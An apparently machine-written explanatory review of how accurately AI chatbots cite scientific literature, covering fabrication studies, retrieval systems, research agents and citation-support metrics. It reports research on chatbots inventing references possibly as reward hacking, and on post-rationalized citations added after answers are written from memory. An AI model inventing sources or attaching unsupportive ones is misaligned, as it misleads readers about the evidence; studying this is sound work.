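# How reliable are AI-generated scientific answers, and how is their use of the literature tested?

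## What a well-sourced scientific answer is, and how chatbots produce one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that generate a reply one word or part of a word at a time. People increasingly ask them scientific questions, and the reply often resembles a short literature review, with references to journal articles or web pages. A reply can look like this without being well sourced. In a well-sourced answer, the references lead to real publications, those publications support the statements that cite them, and the answer as a whole fairly represents what researchers have found.

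Human authors also cite sources inaccurately. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, who warned that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 referenced statements and references, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, about half of them seriously. A chatbot's error rate is best compared with that figure, not with zero.

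What goes wrong in a chatbot's answer depends a good deal on how the program came by its references.

### References written from memory

In the simplest setup, the model uses only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, including reference lists. It learns what references look like, but it has no catalogue of papers to consult. When a user asks for a reference, the model generates a likely surname, then a likely second surname given the first, then a likely title given the surnames, and so on down to the page numbers.

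*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example of a fabricated reference, meaning a reference to a publication that does not exist. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with "RFM and CLV" in the title and a volume and page range in a journal of direct marketing. The article does not exist, but Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, the journal is real, and a real paper has "RFM and CLV" in its title. The reference is plausible because most of its parts come from real sources.

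Chatbots cite famous papers more accurately. Niimi had GPT-4.1 list 100 papers on twenty computing topics, and 81 of them corresponded to real papers. Among those 81, the generated record matched the true one more closely as the paper's citation count rose (a correlation of 0.75), and the match was almost word for word beyond roughly 1,000 citations. The sample is small and covers one model and one field, but the pattern is what one would expect, since a heavily cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists, which makes its record the likely text for a model to generate.

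Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this on a mathematical footing. Suppose someone uses a model as a classifier, accepting as valid every statement to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold, and tests it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Call the classifier's error rate c, and call g the rate at which the same model generates errors when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

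g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, there are far more wrong answers than right ones and no pattern to help the classifier, so c is large and the model must generate errors. A related bound concerns rare facts: if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a freshly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The fourth author of an obscure paper is much the same sort of fact. Three chatbots, asked for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, produced three different titles, all wrong.

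Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most standard tests for comparing models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that always answers will beat one that abstains when unsure.

A model's internal activity can differ between remembered and invented references, even when the text it writes gives no sign of the error. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as it processed references. The probes detected wrong fields well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a probe trained on one field, such as authors, scored near chance on the others. This is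 consistent with the model putting a reference together from parts rather than recalling a single record.

### References taken from retrieved passages

Retrieval changes the task. Before the model writes, a search program looks for relevant text in a collection or on the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system of this type for scientific questions. It works as follows:

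1. Asai and colleagues cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and converted each block into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together.
2. The system converts the user's question in the same way and takes the 100 nearest blocks. It adds results from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and from a web search.
3. A further model scores each block for relevance to the question. The system keeps the best, allows at most three from any one paper, and favours papers with many citations.
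4. The language model writes a draft with markers that tie sentences to blocks. It then generates up to three comments on the draft and revises accordingly, with a new search where a comment identifies missing material.
5. In a last pass the model looks for statements that need a source and lack one, and inserts a citation.

A reference produced this way points to a document that the system has found, which removes the main cause of fabricated references. The bibliographic details can also come straight from the database. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search and found that they tended to get the first author of a real paper right but invent the co-authors. The researchers suggest that retrieval should supply the whole record, so that the model doesn't have to fill in any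 details.

Even with retrieval, the model writes the sentence before the reference by predicting likely words. Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that retrieval improves accuracy but does not eliminate errors. A citation also does not show that the model used the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory, then cites a passage containing the word "Berlin". They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiments it accounted for up to 57% of citations. The last pass in OpenScholar is similar in that it also adds sources to sentences that are already written.

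How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the references. Someone who only wants to verify the sentence can do so if the cited passage happens to support it. But a reader who assumes the references show where the answer came from will be misled, and won't discover this by comparing the sentence with the passage.

### Research agents

A research agent, often sold as "deep research", repeats this cycle many times before it writes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the cycle to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. After each result, the model generates its next action, and the fetched pages accumulate in a pool of evidence. Once it stops, it writes a report from the question and the pool.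 *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes commercial and open-source agents as converging on this loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (February 2025), the company trained its agent on difficult browsing tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The agent learned from this training to plan a search, backtrack, and cite specific sentences or passages. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users of the current product can edit the plan before the search begins and inspect the sources and a history of the run afterwards.

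A longer loop can fail in more places. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on snippets without opening the page, stop before they have enough evidence, or overlook a conflict between two sources. Sometimes the collected sources don't cover a point that the report's structure requires, and the agent fills the gap from memory. That part of the report then has the same weakness as an answer from the simplest setup, which uses no retrieval, but its headings and references look no different.

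### Six questions about a referenced claim

*FactAppeal* (2025) defines a claim in a news report as a sentence that mainly makes a statement about the external world and could be true or false. The source is the cited publication, or the relevant passage in it. A checker can ask six questions about a claim and its source, and each tends to take more work to answer than the one before.

| | Question | What the checker needs |
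|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the publication exist? | Bibliographic databases |
| Details | Are its author, title, year and identifier right? | The publication's record |
| Topic | Is it about the subject of the claim? | Usually the abstract |
| Support | Does it bear out the claim? | The text, and the training to read it |
| Balance | Does the claim represent the body of evidence fairly? | The other studies, whatever their results |
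| Truth | Is the claim true? | Good evidence about the world, which may not exist yet |

The popular word "hallucination" doesn't distinguish between several of these errors. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) notes that people use it for wrong details in a reference to a real paper, references that lead to no real paper, and misattribution.

The following example, including the drug and the trial, is invented. A user asks a chatbot about treatments for migraine. The chatbot replies, "Tavoprine prevents migraine in adults and children," and cites one source, a 2021 randomised trial by Brandt and Ivers.

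A checker confirms that a cited paper exists by searching for its title and finding it. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for each title and called a reference fabricated when none held a match. This method carries a small risk of mislabeling a real paper that none of the four indexes lists.

**Details.** Authors, journal, year and identifier all match. If one had been wrong, this would be a bibliographic error, which the checker would need to distinguish from a fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. Another reference credited a Nature feature to "Jo, A.", apparently a fragment of the name of its illustrator, Paweł Jońca. Chatbots can also name a real paper but get its details wrong. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues,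 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, but Opus gave the right authors for 79% of them and Sonnet for 29%.

**Topic.** Brandt and Ivers did test tavoprine against migraine, so the reference passes.

**Support.** Their trial enrolled 240 adults with chronic migraine. Over twelve weeks, monthly headache days fell by five on the drug and by three on placebo. The trial included no children, and it showed a reduction in headaches rather than prevention. The reference therefore does not support the claim, even though it exists, its details are correct and it is on topic. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine ways in which a citation can misrepresent a real source, from a changed number to a reversed finding. This one might count as over-generalization or as partial evidence. Mogull gives a real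 example in which an author cited an article by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article deals with treatment and does not mention causes. It is easy to confuse whether a source is on topic with whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined automated judges, which are language models that decide whether a source supports a claim. Their instructions for relevance overlapped with those for factual support, and the judges disagreed most often about sources that were on topic but did not match the facts in the claim.

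**Balance.** Suppose the chatbot had instead written, "Tavoprine reduces monthly headache days in adults with chronic migraine." The Brandt and Ivers trial supports this claim, but suppose four other trials, two of them larger, found no difference from placebo and the answer leaves them out. The answer then lacks balance even though its source supports the claim, and a reader could not discover this from the Brandt and Ivers paper, however carefully they read it. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* lists such one-sided citation among the habits of human authors. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* identifies favourable references to already retracted papers as a related sign of biased citation.

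**Truth.** If tavoprine does nothing and Brandt and Ivers got their result by chance, the second version of the claim is false, even though its reference is real, accurate, relevant and supports it.

### Support and truth

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to [the source], [the claim]." They deliberately compare the claim only with the source, without judging whether the claim is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

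A claim can match its source and still be false, or be true without support from its source. Shao recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited a real April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that cites a passage about Berlin's night-life for the statement "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which is true but not supported by the passage.

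Many papers state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced these figures through more than 3,500 documents. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that either had no data behind the number or didn't contain the number. Someone who cites a report that merely repeats "70%" still passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues. The figure might be about right, since Puy and colleagues put the plausible range for water at 45% to 90%, but the reference doesn't show that anybody measured it.

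Balance is similarly difficult, because the published literature may itself be lopsided. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) examined 105 antidepressant trials on file with the US drug regulator, which had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others, and ten of those 25 appeared positive in print because outcomes were omitted or rearranged. Only four of the 77 published trials clearly reported that the drug had done no better than placebo. The positive trials were also cited about three times as often.

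De Vries and colleagues still regard antidepressants as effective, but they argue that the literature makes the drugs look better than the trials did. A chatbot that faithfully summarised every published paper would repeat this exaggeration. A chatbot whose search favours highly cited papers, as OpenScholar's does, would probably exaggerate the benefit further.

### Expert labels and agreement between raters

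A program can usually check whether a cited source exists and whether its details are correct by looking them up. Someone has to judge whether the source supports the claim, and the criteria after that also require judgment. An expert label is a verdict on a claim by a person trained in the field, and researchers grade both chatbots and automated judges against these labels. *ExpertQA* (2023) asked its experts to label separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is factual.

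Experts do not always agree, so studies commonly have two raters label the same claims independently. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the share of claims on which the raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater calls half of the claims supported, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

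In Liu and colleagues' study, two researchers sorted faulty citations into categories with kappas of 0.76 and 0.63, though the samples were only 15 and 49. In the medical studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled, the seven that reported agreement averaged 0.73. Baethge and Jergas add that there is no gold standard and that the assessment always involves personal judgement. An example from Rashkin and colleagues shows why. A source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater has to do the arithmetic, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions.

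## Invented references and how they were counted, 2023 to 2026

The earliest tests checked only whether a cited publication exists. Researchers asked a chatbot for references, looked each one up, and counted those they could not find. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) used a version of this test that later researchers copied. In April 2023 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year courses at American universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt told the chatbot to act as an academic researcher and cite at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references.

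Walters and Wilder searched for each reference in Google Scholar, PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), Scopus, WorldCat and several other places. Before calling a reference fabricated, they also looked through the journal issue where it should have appeared. They accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors, so they counted a real article credited to the wrong journal as a bibliographic error, not a fabrication.

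GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Most of the improvement came in journal articles, where the rate fell from 73% to 18%. Both versions fabricated 70% of the book chapters they cited, though they cited only 33 chapters between them. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, usually in the year, volume or page numbers. One of the papers GPT-3.5 wrote included a note that its bibliography entries were samples, "not meant to represent actual sources".

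A reference can be real and still be the wrong one to cite, so Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) compared chatbots' references with those in 11 systematic reviews about the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the criteria that the human reviewers had used to choose studies. The analysis covered 471 references, apparently 362 from the chatbots and 109 from the reviews. GPT-3.5 fabricated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Bard 91.4%. Precision, which here means the share of a chatbot's references that also appeared in the human review, was 9.4% for GPT-3.5, 13.4% for GPT-4 and zero for Bard. Recall, the share of the human reviewers' references that the chatbot found, was 11.9%, 13.7% and zero. A test that checked only whether papers exist would have accepted 85 of GPT-4's 119 references, but the human reviewers had included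 only 16 of those 85.

Aljamaan and Malki (2024) replaced the yes-or-no count with a score that adds up faults in six bibliographic details and in the reference's relevance to the prompt. They asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, and Perplexity scored 7. Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for finding papers, scored 1. Bard produced no references. The most common fault was irrelevance, which affected 62% of the 500 references, and 34% had a wrong title.

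By this time, estimates of GPT-3.5's fabrication rate varied too widely to give a single figure. Walters and Wilder list other studies of GPT-3.5 that reported rates of 47% and 69% in medicine and 94% in geography. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote introductions to papers on ten topics, and only about a quarter of its 102 references could not be found. OpenAI may have updated GPT-3.5 between these tests, but a range from 25% to 94% must be largely due to differences in how the researchers tested it.

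### Counts on later models

Two years after the first count, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) used similar prompts and a similar definition in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 references (20%) did not exist. That is close to the earlier figure for GPT-4, although Asai and colleagues reported 78% to 90% for GPT-4o when they tested it against OpenScholar. Linardon and colleagues also found errors in 45% of the 141 real references, most often a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article.

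By 2026 many users had a chatbot that could search the web. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from American guidelines on orthopaedic surgery into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5, which produced 350 answers and 2,736 references. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.13% of the references, and only 49.34% were correct in all seven details that the students checked. Only 28 answers (8%) had no error in any reference. Fewer answers would have been error-free if the errors had been spread at random, so the errors must have clustered in some answers. Only one student checked each reference, so the count may include some grading mistakes.

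The lowest rate comes from cardiology. For *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT-5, with web search on, four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. They worded each question in four ways and asked for ten references each time. They traced every reference, though some had small errors. They then asked for longer lists, matching the number of studies in a published systematic review on each question (14, 11, 22 and 12). They could not trace ten of these 59 references (17%), and all ten came after the eleventh place in their list.

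Recent models did much worse without search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 with web search turned off. Each model was asked for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, and told not to invent any. Two specialists checked the references without knowing which model had produced them, and their verdicts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91). They found that 55% of the 300 references contained an error and 28.3% were complete fabrications. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

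That ranking does not hold in other studies. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, collected 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots, across subjects from health to the humanities. They found that 26.5% were entirely accurate and nearly 40% were flawed or fabricated, but Grok and DeepSeek invented none. Copilot, Perplexity and Claude did worst. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every tool returned invented references, usually in its first reply, except OpenEvidence, which is made for medical questions.

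*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count. The researchers asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and used a program to look up the titles of about 332,000 references. DeepSeek had the lowest fabrication rate, 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest, 95%. Grok, which had invented no references in the eight-chatbot comparison, had a rate of 80% here.

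Topaz and colleagues tested a task closer to what a writer might need. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models fabricated a reference in 55% of 24,518 responses. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026. The newest of these came out in May, and developers have since superseded the models tested.

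### Why the rates do not form one curve

These figures don't establish a trend in fabrication, mainly because the studies measured different things. In date order, the figures fall from 55% to 18%, stay there until 2025, and then drop to 7% or zero.

One example shows how much depends on the definition of "fabricated". Xu and colleagues came across a published paper that cites a 2019 work by Kenny and Keane as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". No database they tried had that title. A long manual search turned up a paper by the same authors at the same conference, whose title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning". Suppose a chatbot had written this reference:

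- Walters and Wilder would probably have called it real, with an error in the title, because the authors match and the title is recognisable.
- Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli counted a reference as fabricated if two of three details (title, first author and year) were wrong. Only the title is wrong here, so it would have passed.
- The program that Xu and colleagues used to grade the 13 models compares titles alone and requires a similarity above 0.9, so it would have counted the reference as invented.
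- Bernstein and colleagues counted any study missing from PubMed as fabricated. PubMed covers biomedicine and probably has no record of a paper from a computing conference.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measured how much the fabrication rate depends on the definition of fabrication. Ten models produced 69,557 references, and a program scored each one out of 100 for similarity to the closest real record, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. With a pass mark of 80, 45.3% of GPT-4o-mini's references counted as fabricated, compared with 16.7% when the pass mark was 65. Across the ten models, the range fell from 11–57% to 9–24%. The lower mark seems more accurate, since 71 of the 75 references checked that scored between 65 and 79 were real. Most references counted as fabricated under the stricter rule are therefore real works cited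 with errors. The choice of pass mark also affects the ranking of the models, with GPT-5-nano second under one rule and fifth under the other.

| Study | Models | What counted as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | No near-match for title and authors | 55%, 18% |
| Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard | Two of title, first author and year wrong | 40%, 29%, 91% |
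| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | No close match for title and authors | 20% |
| Naser | Ten models | Similarity score below 80 (or below 65) | 11–57% (9–24%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models | No title with similarity above 0.9 | 14–95% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Non-existent, absent from PubMed, or with an identifier that matches no study | 7% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Untraceable by DOI and title | 0% in short lists, 17% in longer ones |
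| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Not found in three databases or by DOI | 27%, 8%, 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | No matching title in four indexes | 10–98% |

A fabrication rate also depends on what the researchers divide by. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but it declined 52% of the requests, explaining that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. When it answered, it fabricated 21% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13%. Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong reference is for the user than no reference. Models also differ in how many references they give. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT gave 152 and Claude 43, so a pooled rate for that set would mostly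 reflect ChatGPT's references.

**Web search.** GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile unless search matters. Xu and colleagues found that it fabricated 51% of its references. The orthopaedic study found 7% with search available, and the cardiology study found none in short lists with search on. Yet when Xu and colleagues turned on search together with step-by-step reasoning, the average fabrication rate across their 13 models barely changed, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. They interpret this as a sign that the models are limited by what they know about the literature. Their result doesn't show that search is useless, because they reached the models through an outside company's interface and could not use each developer's full search system. A better test would ask the same product the same questions with search on and off. Bernstein and colleagues could not do this because ChatGPT determined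 when to search, and they did not record when it did.

Models invented a larger share of their references on obscure subjects in nearly every study that compared subjects. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied far less. In neurocritical care, the three models together invented 7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, where there are several large trials, and 50% on combined brain monitoring, where there are none. The average fabrication rate in *GhostCite* ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on subjects with a broad scientific consensus.

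This fits the previous section's account that a model reproduces a record more accurately the more often that record appeared in training. The effect of a narrower question is less clear. Linardon and colleagues asked for a general review of each disorder and a specialised one on digital treatments. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, compared with 17% in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had a somewhat lower rate. Each of these percentages is based on 17 to 36 references.

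**Recent papers.** New publications cause the same difficulty as obscure ones, because few or no copies of their details had appeared when the model was trained. In *GhostCite*, the invented share rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. All ten models that Naser tested fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. The neurocritical care prompt required papers from 2020 or later, which made that test harder than one that let the model cite classics.

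Nine of the ten references that ChatGPT-5 fabricated in Di Febo and colleagues' study came from one list. It was the longest, with 22 entries, and covered a broad, emerging topic, so the effects of length and topic cannot be separated. A list of 14 on an established topic contained no fabrications. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT-5 began inventing references when asked for more than the literature could supply, but the human reviewers had found 22 suitable studies. Perhaps ChatGPT-5 ran out of search results and completed the list from memory.

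*GhostCite* found no consistent difference in the rate of invented references between requests for 10, 20 or 30 references. This would be expected if the explanation from search results is right, because a model that produces references from memory does so from the first one.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, and they suggest that newer models usually invent references less often. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both studies that tested them together. In Naser's test, the rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 57% against 49%, and was still slightly worse under the looser pass mark. Size matters too, since Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest model named the fewest real papers for every developer that supplied models of several sizes.

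### How the errors form

Most fabricated references, like the one on RFM analysis, are built from real parts. In the 2023 papers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only about 5% of the fabricated works named a journal, book or publisher that did not exist. When Naser sorted the references that failed the stricter pass mark, 58% were probably real papers with wrong details and 31% were corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6% resembled no indexed publication.

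Bernstein and colleagues describe how ChatGPT-5 mixed up the parts of references. It cut titles short, or joined the beginning of one paper's title to the end of another's. It omitted authors or added people who had worked on related studies. When it gave the wrong journal, the volume and pages were often wrong too. Word-by-word prediction would produce this last pattern, although the researchers did not test the cause. References to papers with distinctive titles and author groups seemed to be correct more often.

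Models can also build invented references from material in the prompt. In *GhostCite*, Grok fabricated all its references in the field of artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of the papers given as examples in the prompt.

Identifiers are particularly prone to error because their digits are arbitrary, whereas a title can be partly guessed from the subject. ChatGPT-5 gave a wrong PubMed number for 37% of its references, sometimes off by a single digit. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence, so a slightly wrong number usually leads to another article. Linardon and colleagues followed the DOIs attached to 33 fabricated references, and 21 led to real but unrelated papers. One model tested by Topaz and colleagues paired the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart with the number of a paper on orthodontics. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a reference is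 correct, and a reader needs to check that the linked article has the title given in the reference.

A missing identifier is also a weak sign that a reference is fabricated. In the neurocritical care study, 54% of the fabricated references lacked one, compared with 26% of the others. Seifi and Seyfi think GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 may leave out identifiers they are unlikely to get right, but DeepSeek-V3 attached one to all eight of its fabrications. DOI accuracy also varies by field. Mugaanyi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of GPT-3.5's references were real in both the natural sciences and the humanities, but the DOI was correct for 33% of the references in the sciences and 9% in the humanities, where publishers have been slower to adopt the system.

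Studies differ on which details are most often wrong. In 2023, GPT-4 made mistakes in the author names of only 6% of the real works it cited, and more often got dates and page numbers wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was right in 97%, the year in 96% and the author list in only 52%. The results may differ partly because biomedical papers tend to have many authors, and partly because Topaz and colleagues counted an author list as right only if every listed name was correct and in order.

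Niimi's results on famous papers suggest that word prediction alone can account for the correct references a program gives. Repeated requests also suggest this. When Xu and colleagues repeated a prompt, well-known papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net, kept coming back, whereas invented references tended to change from one run to the next. Walters and Wilder had guessed that ChatGPT might recognise references and copy them exactly, and that it fabricates them when it fails to do so.

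A reference is also more likely to be real when several models produce it. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles produced by only one model matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those produced by three or more. A user who kept only the references that several models agree on would get mostly real papers, but the list would favour those that are already famous.

### Asking for references, and what training rewards

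Chatbots rarely give formal references unless asked. Naser put 303 questions to each of the ten models without asking for sources, and a program that searched the replies found no formal citations. Asking for references therefore triggers the invented ones, at least in models without search. This doesn't explain why a model invents a reference when it could reply that it has none.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training encourages models to invent references. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what that measure was supposed to capture. An answer with references looks well supported, so a rater who doesn't look them up may prefer it whether or not they exist.

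Naboulsi tested openly available models, saved at different stages of training, on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. The correct sources are well known for a third of the questions and obscure for another third, and the rest have none. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi then kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of about 48 percentage points. A prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length explains only part of the increase.

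Naboulsi also trained a simple model of a careless rater, which based its ratings only on the surface features of citations, not on whether they existed. It rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

These results are consistent with reward hacking, but instruction-following could also plausibly explain them. A model trained to follow instructions supplies references because the user asked for them, even if no rater ever rewarded a fake one. Naboulsi also predicted from the reward-hacking account that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and this did not happen. The paper's answer is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the matter, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for instance with and without a penalty for nonexistent references, and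 then count the fabrications.

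## Testing whether the source supports the claim, 2023 to 2025

Once chatbots could search the web, most of their references led to real pages, so counting fabricated references no longer caught most of their errors. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives two examples in which GPT-4 with web search cited a real source that did not support its claim. In one answer, GPT-4 stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups of people, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion. In another, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which the current runs one way, but the source it cited mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

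Models that answer from memory also misrepresent real papers. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order (the pattern of directions in which magnetic moments point) of 18 materials. When the model answered from memory and cited a real paper with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time. The rate was 5% when Sun and Peng gave the model the abstracts from one literature search, and 7% for an agent that searched repeatedly. Retrieval therefore seems to reduce this error as well as fabrication, although the sample covers only one field.

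### Recall, precision and F1

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures that later tests have adopted or adapted. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into statements. Liu, Zhang and Liang used whole sentences, while some later researchers use single facts.
2. Set aside statements that don't need a source, such as a question to the user or a remark by the chatbot about itself. Liu, Zhang and Liang kept every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.
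3. Fetch the sources that each remaining statement cites.
4. Decide whether those sources support the statement, using the "according to the source" test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed. A person can do this, or an automated judge.

The verdicts give two proportions:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / all citations

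Recall falls when the answer contains claims that nothing backs up, and precision falls when it contains useless references. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 10 statements that need a source, and its citations fully support 7 of them. Of its 12 citations, 9 help support a statement. Recall is 7/10, or 0.70, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.70 / (0.75 + 0.70), or about 0.72.

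It is harder to define when a citation "helps", because a statement may need several sources. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, wanted a rule that a program could apply, so they test what happens when they take a citation away. They call a citation irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- it does not fully support the statement by itself, and
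- the statement's other citations still fully support it without this one.

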